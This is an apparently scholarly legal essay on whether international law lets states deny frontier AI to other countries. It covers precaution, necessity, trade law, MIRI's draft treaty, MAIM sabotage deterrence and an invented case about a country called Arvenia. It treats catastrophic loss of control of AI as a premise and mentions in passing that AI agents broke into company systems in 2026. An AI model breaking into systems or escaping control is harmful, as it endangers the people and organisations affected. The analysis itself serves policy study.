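Druzin and colleagues base a duty to regulate AI on Principle 15 and on Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who wrote that precaution could be an obligation to act even when the evidence is inconclusive. They also cite a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, in which the EU's highest court held that the EU had to act once it knew of serious scientific information suggesting that a fairly new product might harm health.

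Because lawyers dispute whether precaution binds states by itself, Druzin and colleagues add a second basis, the right to life. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments may not kill people arbitrarily, and they must also protect people from threats to life, including threats that private companies create.
2. The threat need not come from a person. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights applied the duty to mudslides in Russia.
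3. The threat need not be imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee expects governments to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and in 2022 it considered a complaint against Australia about rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead.
4. The Committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have both endorsed precaution against environmental threats to life.
5. Governments must therefore keep assessing the risk from AI, and must regulate how companies license, operate, secure and supervise it.

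The third and fourth steps are weaker than they look. The Committee found that Australia had breached other rights of the islanders who complained, but not their right to life. When a threat concerns particular people, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew of a "real and immediate risk", which is much closer to the standard for necessity. And the endorsements of precaution were about the environment. Still, the European Court has applied the duty to protect life to a waste site, a reservoir and hospitals before anyone could identify a specific threat. It is not obvious that a laboratory should be treated differently if a government's own scientists are worried about it.

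This is a fairly good argument for supervising laboratories at home, but it does little to justify restricting other states. An article on Just Security, a law and policy website, likewise describes an arguable duty to take care over AI agents that a state allows companies to develop and deploy in its own territory. According to the Inter-American Court, the duty may protect people who live elsewhere. The European Court took a narrower view in April 2024, when it refused to let six young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. Even on the Inter-American view, the state where the danger starts is responsible for it, and its neighbours gain no power to intervene.

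States that deny others a technology could reply that they also have a duty to protect their own people from foreign laboratories. The International Court of Justice addressed a much stronger version of this argument in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It held that the duty to prevent genocide can require a state to use its influence beyond its borders, but added that "every State may only act within the limits permitted by international law". If the duty to prevent genocide does not excuse an unlawful act, a duty to guard against a technology whose risks are uncertain is unlikely to excuse one.

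The duty would matter more if the restricted state broke it by leaving its laboratories unsupervised. Other states could then consider countermeasures, as they could if it breached the duty of prevention. But this argument would apply to the United States and China long before it applied to most of the countries they might restrict.

### Permission to act on uncertain evidence

James Crawford wrote that precaution can be read as justifying regulation when there is no clear evidence about a risk. Druzin and colleagues call this weaker than reading it as a duty, but think it can help protect governments from claims under trade and investment law. They accept that this reading does not release a state from its obligations under those laws.

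The most useful trade ruling for states that deny technology to others is about asbestos. France banned asbestos products from January 1997, and Canada, a large exporter, complained to the WTO. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the ban under GATT's Article XX, the exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. It said a government may rely in good faith on "a divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion" and need not follow the majority of scientists. Researchers who fear extinction from AI include some of the most respected people in the field, so states that restrict AI on that basis would meet this part of the test.

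They would still need more than an opinion. The Appellate Body had used similar words in the beef hormones case in 1998, but the European Community lost. One expert, George Lucier, had estimated that eating meat from hormone-treated cattle would cause one case of breast cancer for every million women. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not derived it from studies of hormone residues in meat. A researcher's personal estimate of the chance of extinction has much the same weakness.

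Article 5.7 of the WTO's food safety agreement allows a government to take provisional measures if it bases them on the information available, seeks more evidence, and reviews them within a reasonable time. Japan failed to meet the last two conditions in 1999, in a dispute over its quarantine tests for different varieties of fruit. A similar clause would work fairly well in an AI treaty, because the restriction would have to change as the evidence did. The existing agreement covers food, pests and diseases, and defines its measures as ones that protect life or health "within the territory of the Member".

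European courts also let governments act early. In 2006 the EU limited the use of fenarimol, a fungicide suspected of disrupting hormones, to a few crops and a short period. Gowan, a company that sold it, challenged the restriction and lost in 2010. The EU's highest court held that precaution justifies restrictions when studies are inconclusive and real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises, provided that the measures are "non-discriminatory and objective".

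In all these cases the government was protecting people in its own market. France kept asbestos out of French buildings but did not try to stop Canada from mining it or selling it to other countries.

### The best authority for acting across borders

Trouwborst's *Third Leg of the Tripod* comes closest to supporting the general right a state would need in order to restrict others. Trouwborst argues that customary law now gives states a right to take precautionary action when they have reasonable grounds to fear significant environmental harm. States could always take precautions at home if they respected other states' rights, but Trouwborst thinks the modern right goes further and "can compete with the legal privileges of other states". Possible conflicts include those with freedom of navigation and trade law. In Trouwborst's view, precaution applies everywhere, from a state's own territory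 to outer space.

Denying states could cite this passage, but it would give them little support. The claim that precaution applies in every country means that Brazil should be careful with Brazilian forests, not that Norway may close a Brazilian sawmill. Competing rights may also outweigh this one, which Trouwborst confines to the environment. The claim that it is customary law also became harder to defend in 2025, when the International Court of Justice described precaution as a guiding principle.

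Trade law offers a more practical precedent, since it suggests that a state may sometimes use access to its own market to influence what happens in another country. In the 1990s the United States required its shrimp boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from the nets, and it barred shrimp from countries that did not require them too. The Appellate Body accepted in 1998 that this ban could fall under Article XX even though the foreign boats were fishing in foreign waters, and pointed out that the turtles also migrated through American waters. It still ruled against the United States, which had applied its rule rigidly and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. The Appellate Body accepted the ban in 2001, after the United States had corrected these faults.

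The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is probably the closest precedent for denying technology to other states. Nagy thinks it may have been the first multilateral treaty to mention precautionary measures. Its parties agreed to stop trading the main ozone-depleting chemicals with states outside the treaty, and to discourage exports of the technology for making and using them. No state challenged these restrictions in GATT or the WTO, and every UN member eventually joined the treaty.

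A group of states that withheld AI chips from countries outside a treaty could fairly compare this to the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties. But the Protocol's parties were themselves phasing out the chemicals. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and later received money to help them. The parties could also allow trade with a non-party that met the same limits. The treaty did not authorise anyone to shut down a non-party's existing factories.

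### Restrictions that exempt their authors

In EU law, a non-discriminatory measure treats comparable cases alike unless there is an objective reason to treat them differently. The non-discrimination condition in *Gowan* does not bind the United States or China, but GATT's Article XX contains a similar one, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail.

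If the United States and China let their own laboratories continue but denied chips to a country that wanted to build its first, they might justify the difference by arguing that their laboratories have more safety researchers and better security. This would be an objective reason if they published a standard, applied it to themselves, and let any country that met it buy chips. If the real criterion were having a frontier laboratory by 2026, it would have nothing to do with safety and would favour the countries most likely to cause a catastrophe soon.

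A halt that also bound the states imposing it would be easier to defend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, forbids its own parties to develop superintelligence. They must also give up activities that bring it materially closer, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. But some AI work would continue under international supervision. Only parties could do this work or own chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The draft denies both to other states "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

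This distinction is reasonable if any state can join and membership is what allows inspectors in. It would be harder to justify against a state that accepted identical inspections but refused to sign, perhaps because it objected to some other part of the treaty. An exception like the Montreal Protocol's, for non-members that met the same limits, would solve this problem.

### Making developers prove safety

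Druzin and colleagues admit that the burden-shifting version of precaution does not yet have enough international support, but they think it makes sense for AI because developers know the most about their own systems and so should have to understand the dangers before putting them on the market. Christopher Weeramantry, a judge of the International Court of Justice, reasoned similarly about nuclear tests in 1995. Caroline Foster argues in *Science and the Precautionary Principle in International Courts and Tribunals* (2011) that reversing the burden is, in theory, consistent with the fairness that rules of proof are meant to serve. But the Court declined to reverse the burden in the *Pulp Mills* case.

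National regulators routinely shift the burden of proof. A drug company has to prove that its product works because it needs a licence to sell it. But no state needs a licence from another to do research on its own territory, so in international law shifting the burden would matter mainly in court or under a treaty.

Several governments have asked courts to stop activities in another country on these grounds. New Zealand asked the Court to halt French nuclear tests in Polynesia, but the Court dismissed the request for procedural reasons, with Weeramantry dissenting. In the dispute over the Danube dams, according to Nagy, Hungary argued that a state whose project is likely to damage another's environment must show that it will not, or else change or even abandon the project. Slovakia replied that such a rule would thwart "the legitimate efforts of States to develop" even where there was no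 evidence of harm. The Court did not adopt Hungary's rule.

In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, across the Irish Sea. The tribunal refused, but said that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them. In 2003, after Malaysia objected to Singapore's land reclamation, ITLOS went further. It ordered Singapore not to carry out the work in ways that might irreparably harm Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment, and told the two governments to set up a group of independent experts. The Singapore order is good authority for limiting an activity inside another state before anyone has proved the harm. But a tribunal with jurisdiction over both countries imposed the limits, and the work did not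 have to stop.

Governments that bypass the courts are in a weaker position. After Uruguay authorised the pulp mills, Argentine protesters blocked the bridges between the two countries for months. In 2006 a tribunal of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, found that Argentina had broken its free-trade commitments by failing to stop the blockades.

For frontier AI, whoever bears the burden of proof will probably lose, since nobody, including American and Chinese laboratories, can yet prove that a highly capable system is safe. States that used this version of precaution to restrict others would have to close their own laboratories too.

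### Whether precaution makes necessity easier to prove

If precaution cannot by itself authorise a restriction, states seeking to deny a technology to others might use it to lower the standard of proof for necessity. Nagy's study of the dam case shows that Hungary had already developed much of this argument.

Slovakia first denied that precaution was a rule of general international law. By the 1997 hearings, its counsel accepted that a credible threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage called for cost-effective measures even without full certainty, but denied that such a threat existed. Hungary answered that the most cost-effective measures in 1989 had been to study the project further and avoid irreversible steps, and that "Build Now, Investigate Later" was incompatible with precaution. Crawford, who had represented Hungary, later found it surprising that the Court avoided a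 principle whose content both sides agreed on.

Nagy's best argument concerns the word "peril". The Court said that peril is different from material damage, and that a distant peril can count if it is certain. Nagy reasons that if what must be certain is not damage, it can only be a risk of damage, and precaution exists to deal with such risks. Denying states could then say they are certain that AI poses a risk, even though they are unsure whether the catastrophe will happen.

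The judgment does not really support this, because the Court also required that the peril be "certain and inevitable". Nagy accepts that the Court excluded perils that are possible but uncertain, and considers this a fault in the judgment. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads the Court as "unequivocal" that precaution applies where the science is uncertain. But the advisory opinion concerned how much care states owe in their own activities, not when a state may breach an obligation to another.

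There is also a principled reason to keep the two standards apart. Principle 15 addresses a government's own delay in protecting the environment, whereas a state that pleads necessity asks another state, which may have done nothing wrong, to accept a breach. If plausible indications of danger were enough to establish necessity, states could abuse the plea as easily as one based on guesses about tiny probabilities.

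In a close case, precaution might still help a court decide which evidence a state could reasonably rely on, or how long it had to wait for better studies when the harm would be irreversible. This would help the state most if its breach were short and it used the time to investigate. Hungary wanted time to study works on its own territory and still lost, so a state that imposes an open-ended restriction on activity in another state's territory should not expect to do much better.

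### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering raises many of the same questions. In its best-known form, aircraft would spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. A single country could do this, and no treaty deals with it specifically. The spraying might shift rainfall, disrupt monsoons and damage the ozone layer, and if it stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise rapidly. Supporters reply that without it, global warming could be catastrophic.

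Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, considers whether the duty of prevention limits this technology before it has hurt anyone. Sulyok describes three ways to read the duty:

- It bans a technology in advance if states cannot use it without causing significant harm across borders.
- It allows the technology with safeguards, such as impact assessments and transparency.
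- It requires states only to limit and repair side effects.

Sulyok rejects the mildest reading because the duty covers the risk of harm as well as harm itself. He thinks there are strong arguments that the duty already makes deployment unlawful. Both stricter approaches appear in AI law. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, while the Council of Europe's convention on AI mostly relies on safeguards.

Sulyok admits that no court has yet found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty where there was no material harm. The International Court of Justice came close in 2015. It held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing the environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. So international law can restrict a project before any harm occurs. But the Court only declared the breach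 and did not order Costa Rica to remove the road.

Sulyok's case for a ban depends on the claim that geoengineering would inevitably harm some countries, because it is meant to change the weather everywhere. Frontier AI development, by contrast, would cause a catastrophe only if something went badly wrong. The reading that allows a technology with safeguards therefore fits AI better, and a state that tested its systems, supervised its laboratories and warned its neighbours about serious risks would probably comply. If scientists showed that a particular training method produced systems nobody could control, the argument for a ban would be much stronger and would cover every state that used the method.

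Sulyok points out that a treaty does not bind states that refuse to join, so a few countries could not agree among themselves to spray the stratosphere and make everyone else accept the damage. By the same rule, a treaty among a few countries could not ban frontier AI development in the others. States can act on their own territory without anyone else's consent, as Mexico did in January 2023 when it announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments after an American start-up had released balloons there.

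### Whether precaution is good policy here

Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between" applies well to denying AI to another state. Letting the state continue might contribute to a catastrophe, but cutting it off might deprive its people of medical treatments, push its researchers into a secret, less safe programme, or start a conflict.

Sunstein's exception for catastrophes, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, lets regulators act on less evidence and leave a large margin of safety. Druzin and colleagues use it to answer critics of AI regulation who rely on Sunstein. They are right that the exception supports regulating AI. It supports denying AI to other states less clearly, because doing so could lead to war between nuclear powers, which is also a catastrophe whose probability nobody can work out. Sunstein also wants regulators to choose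 the least costly means, which favours monitored access over a total ban, and a ban on chip sales over sabotage.

Governments have applied precaution to other states before. In June 2002 President Bush said, "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long." The United States invaded Iraq the following March and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The formal US legal case relied on Security Council resolutions rather than precaution, and refusing to sell chips is very different from an invasion. But Iraq shows how badly a government can misjudge a danger in another country when it decides not to wait for proof.

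John McGinnis, an American law professor, thinks there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. As Druzin and colleagues summarise the argument, the benefits of AI are certain and very large, while experts do not agree that there is any existential risk, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin similarly warned in 2019 that precaution would hold back economic growth and social progress because of exaggerated fears.

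Druzin and colleagues reply that people may get only one chance to keep control of a highly capable system, so proof of the danger could come too late. McGinnis was writing in 2022, and governments know more now, particularly since AI agents broke into company systems in the summer of 2026. But AI has also become much more useful since 2022, so restricting it now means giving up more.

The case for waiting depends largely on whether a clear warning would come in time. Suppose unrestricted development has a 5 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, and a worldwide halt would remove that risk. If a usable warning would precede four out of five such disasters, waiting leaves a 1 per cent chance of extinction, or 82 million expected deaths. If it would precede only one in five, waiting leaves a 4 per cent chance, or 328 million expected deaths. Now suppose a halt would delay a complete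 cure for cancer by ten years. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so the delay would result in roughly 100 million deaths. On these invented figures, McGinnis is right only if warnings are reliable.

Both sides of this argument assume a restriction on AI everywhere. Denying AI to one country without a frontier laboratory would remove only a small part of the risk, and would hardly delay a cure, since laboratories elsewhere were likely to find it first. Neither the fear of extinction nor the hope of a cure is therefore a very strong argument about that country alone. The fear becomes a stronger argument if many such countries are about to build frontier systems, or if the leading laboratories have stopped and this country would be the first to resume development.

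## A worked case: denying frontier AI to a state that poses no specific threat

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is probably the most developed plan for keeping frontier AI from states that will not give it up voluntarily. The institute published it in November 2025. The draft defines superintelligence, which its parties may not build, as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It measures how close a project is by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

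- Parties must prohibit runs above 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros).
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The upper limit is low by current standards, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many operations to train its V3 model in 2024. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

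An executive council would run the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Any amendment the two agreed on would take effect for every party. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored run in writing.

Countries outside the treaty would get much less. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips, and would need authorisation to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the chips in ordinary phones. Outsiders could still rent computing power in the parties' monitored data centres, though the commentary suggests that parties could stop this too. As a last resort, a party with credible evidence that an outsider was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The draft justifies these actions as self-defence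 under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and does not mention the necessity provision in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility.

### Why the treaty would not bind an outsider

A treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, a rule in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that states widely accept as custom. The Convention requires that consent to be express and in writing. India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not breach it when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The Security Council condemned the tests and urged both countries to join. A treaty rule can later bind outsiders as custom, but that requires broad practice by states that are not merely complying with the treaty.

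Several parts of the draft agreement would therefore work only among its members. One clause presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Members could agree to apply that presumption to each other, but in a dispute with an outsider they would have to prove what the outsider was doing. Members would also agree not to treat Protective Actions as aggression. An outsider would not have agreed to this, and the UN Charter's ban on force prevails over other treaties anyway.

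The members would also remain bound by their earlier promises to the outsider, because the United States and China could not release themselves from a promise to a third country by making a new agreement with each other. If two states belong to the WTO and only one joins a later AI treaty, WTO law still governs trade between them.

A state that joined and later left would have a weaker objection, because it would have accepted the withdrawal terms when it ratified the treaty. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the state may still face Protective Actions afterwards. The draft cites as precedent North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and came under UN sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006. But North Korea was legally bound to obey because the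 Security Council has power over every UN member, which a group of treaty parties does not.

### If the leaders keep building

Other proposals would let the leading states continue. The best known is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates two claims made by MAIM's supporters. They predict that such threats will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone, and they recommend that the United States and China improve their AI together, slowly and safely, with the threat of sabotage still in place.

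Supporters do not say that existing law allows this. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* predicts that norms will become more accepting of sabotage "in the name of self-preservation" as governments come to understand the danger. That may well happen, but a state that acted before then would have to justify its actions under current norms.

Either the draft treaty or MAIM might stop a small country from building frontier AI, but the leading states would give it up themselves only under the treaty.

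### A country with a clean record

Arvenia, an invented country of 30 million people, belongs to the WTO but stays outside both arrangements. It has never attacked a neighbour, keeps its treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and has a regulator that inspects its AI laboratories. It wants a model that works well in its own language, mainly for hospitals and schools. It refuses to join the treaty because the United States and China could change the terms without asking it.

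Arvenia has ordered 100,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100, and half have arrived. With all of them, it could complete a run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the draft's upper limit, in about four months. The run would pass the limit in under three hours. If foreign suppliers cancelled the rest of the order, which they could often do lawfully, the run would take about eight months. To stop it altogether, governments would have to act inside Arvenia.

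Arvenia has no hostile intentions, but its project could still be dangerous. If nobody knows how to control a highly capable AI system, a well-meaning government might lose control of one as easily as a hostile government. The law treats attacks and accidents very differently. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union had meant no harm, and Canada did not claim that it had been attacked. Canada sought about 6 million Canadian dollars in compensation and settled for 3 million in 1981, but compensation would be no use after human extinction.

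The draft relies on self-defence, which fits this kind of danger badly because it requires an armed attack and Arvenia is not planning one. Building a powerful technology is not an attack, even if an army could use it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice said that international law limits a state's armaments only by rules the state has accepted. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) criticises the rules on military force for concentrating on how wars start and how states fight them, while largely neglecting what states develop in peacetime. Lubin regards this as a serious gap, particularly for AI, but states would have to fill it with new rules before they could invoke those rules against Arvenia.

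Necessity fits better, because the plea does not depend on anyone's intentions. Admitting that Arvenia is harmless may even help the denying states. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, reports Caroline Foster's argument that courts should interpret "imminent" more generously when the doubt is scientific than when it is about whether somebody will decide to do harm. The doubt about Arvenia is scientific, because its government has already decided to train the model and nobody knows what the training will produce. But Schaller would not extend the argument to cyber operations whose purpose is unclear, because states might then retaliate against each other over misunderstandings.

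### How much risk one country adds

Suppose that AI development by the leading states carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that Arvenia's run would add 0.2 percentage points. Denial could then reduce the total risk from about 10.2 per cent to 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and adding them is slightly inaccurate.

| Situation | Risk if Arvenia builds | Risk if others stop it | Reduction |
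|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders keep building | 10.2% | 10% | 0.2 points, about 2% of the total |
| Leaders have stopped | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2 points, all of the total |
| Leaders have stopped and Arvenia moves ahead of where they were | 3% | 0% | 3 points, all of the total |

With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.2 per cent risk amounts to 16.4 million expected deaths, and the denying states could fairly object to Arvenia imposing it on everyone else. But while they keep building frontier AI themselves, they would have trouble identifying the peril they are acting against. If they mean the whole 10.2 per cent risk, stopping Arvenia would do little to protect anyone, because almost all of that risk would remain. If they mean only Arvenia's share, they are pleading necessity over a one in 500 chance, which a court that requires a clearly established peril is very unlikely to accept.

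Reducing their own risk from 10 per cent to 9.8 per cent would save as many expected lives as stopping Arvenia. They might manage this by delaying one of their own training runs, so stopping Arvenia is not the only way to achieve the reduction.

The denying states could answer that Arvenia is not the only such country. If thirty others had similar plans, together they would add 6 points to the risk, and an exception for the first would encourage the rest. This is a good argument for a general policy. But the leaders would still account for the larger share of the risk, and necessity would not excuse all the breaches at once, because the denying states would have to justify each one to the country that suffered it.

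Much of this changes once the leaders have stopped. They have no large risk of their own left to cut, and denying Arvenia frontier AI now removes all the remaining danger, though it saves no more expected lives in the second row of the table than in the first.

The third row may be more realistic. The draft agreement estimates that if the United States and China halted without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up, probably within a couple of years. If it then continued, it would be working on systems more powerful than any the leaders had built. Its laboratories would probably also have less experience in safety research, so its share of the risk might rise well above 0.2 points.

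Even so, 3 per cent is far from certain, and stopping first would not make a court more likely to find that a catastrophe was imminent. Denial might also remove less risk than the table shows, because part of the danger would remain if Arvenia carried on in secret with fewer chips and less careful supervision.

### What lawyers say about sabotage and necessity

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of Article 25 for a case like Arvenia's. The closest writing covers the sabotage of a rival's AI programme and the use of necessity to justify responses to cyberattacks.

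Corn and Jensen (2024), in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development by interfering with the data it uses. They conclude that this development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not rely on self-defence. In most cases the research is not a prohibited intervention either, so there would be no earlier breach to justify countermeasures. If this is true of China, a great power with a declared plan to lead the world in AI, it is even more clearly true of Arvenia.

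Corn and Jensen nevertheless think that some sabotage would be lawful. International law has no rule against sabotage by computer as such, just as it has none against spying. An operation that stays below the level of force and does not coerce the other state might break no rule, in which case it would need no excuse.

This argument would be hard to use against Arvenia. Corn and Jensen accept that an operation may be coercive if it is meant to dictate another state's actions or take away a legally protected choice, and stopping Arvenia's run would be meant to do that. Many of the governments Kurosaki surveys would also treat the intrusion itself as a breach of sovereignty, so the denying states would probably still need an excuse.

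#### The Tallinn Manual

The main guide to necessity in this area is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of international experts set out how they think existing law applies to cyber operations. It is not a treaty. Its Rule 26 restates the plea of necessity, but Schaller points out that the rule is worded as a permission, whereas Article 25 is worded as a prohibition with exceptions. The conditions about other states' interests and contributing to the danger appear only in the manual's commentary.

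*The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann 2023) gives an example of the kind of case governments have in mind. Engineers in Norway notice violent pressure changes in a gas pipeline under the North Sea and think it will burst within hours. Specialists find hostile software in the control system and trace it to a server near Moscow, but cannot tell who owns the server. Norway could disable the server and plead necessity without first proving that Russia was responsible.

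Norway's plea would be fairly strong, because the engineers can measure the pressure, know roughly when the pipe will fail, and could probably prevent the failure by disabling one server. In Arvenia, nothing has gone wrong yet, and no instrument can show that anything will.

The national positions that CCDCOE collects stay close to cases like Norway's. The Czech Republic requires a peril that is "clearly established" on the evidence available. The Netherlands accepts that the damage may not have happened yet and that its source may be unknown, but the damage must be imminent and objectively verifiable. One of its examples is an attack that makes almost the entire internet inaccessible. France says its measures would remain peaceful and would not seriously harm a vital interest of the affected state. Germany comes closest to a sliding scale, since it would accept a less grave peril where the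 interest is more important. But denying states can already meet the gravity condition, and none of these governments says it would accept a less certain peril.

#### The last chance to act

The *Tallinn Manual* experts' view of timing does help a state that denies another state access to frontier AI. They thought a peril could be imminent when the last opportunity to prevent it was about to pass, even if the harm itself was further off. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) reports their example, in which a state has reliable intelligence that a private group is going to launch a serious cyberattack, and waiting would risk losing the chance to stop it.

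Denying states could argue that their last chance to prevent the harm comes before Arvenia's training run ends, because once a dangerous model exists, people can copy it and it may be able to act on its own. This is a good reason to treat the start of the run, or some point during it, as the relevant moment. Schaller doubts that the last-chance test reflects customary law and thinks it would make the plea of necessity easy to abuse. The earlier a state acts, the stronger its evidence should have to be that the harm is likely and that nothing else would prevent it.

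The test also deals only with timing. In the experts' example, the state has reliable intelligence that the attack is coming. Arimatsu and Schmitt say that the threat must be objectively likely or already under way. The denying states may be right that this is their last chance to stop Arvenia and still be unable to show that anything terrible will happen if they miss it.

#### Offers of help

Arimatsu and Schmitt say that other states may not act against a threat themselves if the state where it arises is willing and able to deal with it. The denying states would therefore have to show Arvenia their evidence and ask it to stop before doing anything else. A country that inspects its own laboratories might well agree to a pause.

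Most of the experts thought that a state must accept a lawful offer of help from a third country before it pleads necessity, while a minority would consider only what the state could do by itself. Suppose Switzerland offered to host Arvenia's run in a data centre where independent inspectors could halt it. The majority would require the denying states to accept that offer if it was likely to work, but the minority would let them ignore it. Ignoring it seems hard to defend when the alternative is to break into an innocent country's computers.

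Arimatsu and Schmitt also treat the other state's essential interests as a fixed limit. On their reading, the plea would fail if the operation disabled computers that ran Arvenia's hospitals, so an operation should affect only the training run.

The experts were also divided over whether necessity could ever excuse the use of force. Those who thought it could worried that a state would otherwise have no remedy against an attack it could not attribute to anyone. That worry does not apply here, because the denying states know who is running the data centre and can talk to its government. Schaller rejects force under necessity altogether.

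Lahmann adds that if states come to owe each other a certain standard of computer security, a state that neglects its own systems may lose the plea of necessity because it contributed to the danger. If, for example, an American laboratory secured a model so badly that thieves copied it, and Arvenia's researchers later built on the copy, the United States would have contributed through carelessness as well as through its own research.

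### How the answer changes with the facts

The first row of the table below is Arvenia's case as described. Each later row adds facts to the one above it, except the last, which stands alone. The "finding" is a conclusion by a respected independent body, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, that a run like Arvenia's would probably lead to a catastrophic loss of control. No such finding exists. The entries are predictions because no court has decided a case of this kind.

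| Facts | Necessity, leaders still building | Necessity, leaders have stopped | Precaution | GATT security exception (chip sales only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concern about AI | Fails | Fails, because the peril is unproved | Supports care and research at home, but excuses no breach | Probably fails |
| A finding, with the run years away | Fails | Probably fails, because there is time for other measures | Arvenia must take much more care | Probably fails, unless the finding causes a crisis between states |
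| A finding, with the run about to start | Very probably fails | Arguable, but weak if nobody has offered monitored access | Arvenia may have to pause and consult other states | Arguable |
| The same, and Arvenia has refused monitored access | Probably fails | Could succeed for a short and narrow restriction | Arvenia probably breaches its duty of prevention if it starts | Arguable, and stronger in an open crisis |
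| The Security Council orders the denial | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Succeeds |

The second column seems unfavorable to the denying states because any finding strong enough to prove the danger in Arvenia would also apply to their own laboratories. If runs of 10^27 operations probably end in disaster, the United States and China should stop theirs first, since theirs are at least as large. They could avoid this result only if the finding concerned something particular to Arvenia, such as a training method that nobody else used. A rule that exempted the states that wrote it would also face a problem under the non-discrimination condition in trade law.

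Necessity has a real chance of succeeding only in the third column's case. Even there, the leaders might lose the plea because they contributed to the danger before they stopped. A court that accepted the plea would probably require the restriction to cover only the dangerous run and to end once someone found a safe way to carry it out.

How much Arvenia's refusal counted against it would depend on which inspections it had refused. A state has no general duty to admit foreign inspectors, and Arvenia might reasonably distrust inspectors who reported to Washington and Beijing. If it turned them away but offered to admit a team from the UN or from neutral countries, the denying states would still have another way to protect themselves. The refusal would count heavily against Arvenia only if it rejected every credible form of inspection.

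By that stage Arvenia would very probably have broken its duty to use due diligence to prevent harm abroad, because it had started a run after an authoritative warning and let nobody check it. Arvenia would dispute whether that duty covers AI, but threatened states could consider countermeasures, which would not require them to prove that they had no other way to protect themselves. Necessity would therefore matter less in the circumstances where it is most plausible, because the denying states would have a more ordinary ground for acting.

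The Security Council is the exception. If it found a threat to the peace, a phrase it has interpreted broadly, it could order every state to stop supplying Arvenia and order Arvenia to cancel its run. The UN Charter does not require the Council to treat countries equally, so its permanent members could lawfully stop Arvenia while their own laboratories carried on. A statement of concern alone would be useful evidence of the danger but would not authorise anyone to break an obligation.

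### When the denied state pleads necessity

Arvenia needs no excuse for training a model, because no rule that binds it forbids this. It might need one for what it does after other states deny it frontier AI. Suppose it takes over a foreign-owned data centre with 30,000 chips on its territory, in breach of an investment treaty. It says that AI agents operating from abroad are attacking its hospitals and electricity grid, and that it needs its own capable model to defend them.

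Arvenia's plea could be stronger than the one against it. The Dutch government holds that electricity, water and banking are certainly essential interests. If the attacks had already begun, Arvenia could prove the peril from its own records. It had little part in creating the technology. The investor's home state would lose money, which tribunals have not treated as a serious impairment of an essential interest. Arvenia would still have to show that it could not buy an adequate defence from anyone. That would be much easier to show if the denying states had also blocked its access to foreign AI services. Arvenia might have to pay the owner for the chips.

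Arvenia could also use the denying states' argument against them. In the first situation above, their laboratories create 10 points of risk and Arvenia's creates 0.2. If a risk of 0.2 points were enough to excuse an operation against Arvenia's data centre, a risk fifty times larger should excuse an operation against theirs. The United States and China would not accept that, and would correctly reply that nobody had proved the danger and that Arvenia had other ways to protect itself.

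Arvenia could hardly carry out such an operation anyway. Article 25 formally gives it the same plea as the United States, but only the United States could cut off the other state's chips. According to Lahmann, some scholars objected when the Commission was drafting the rule that a general plea of necessity would favour powerful states.
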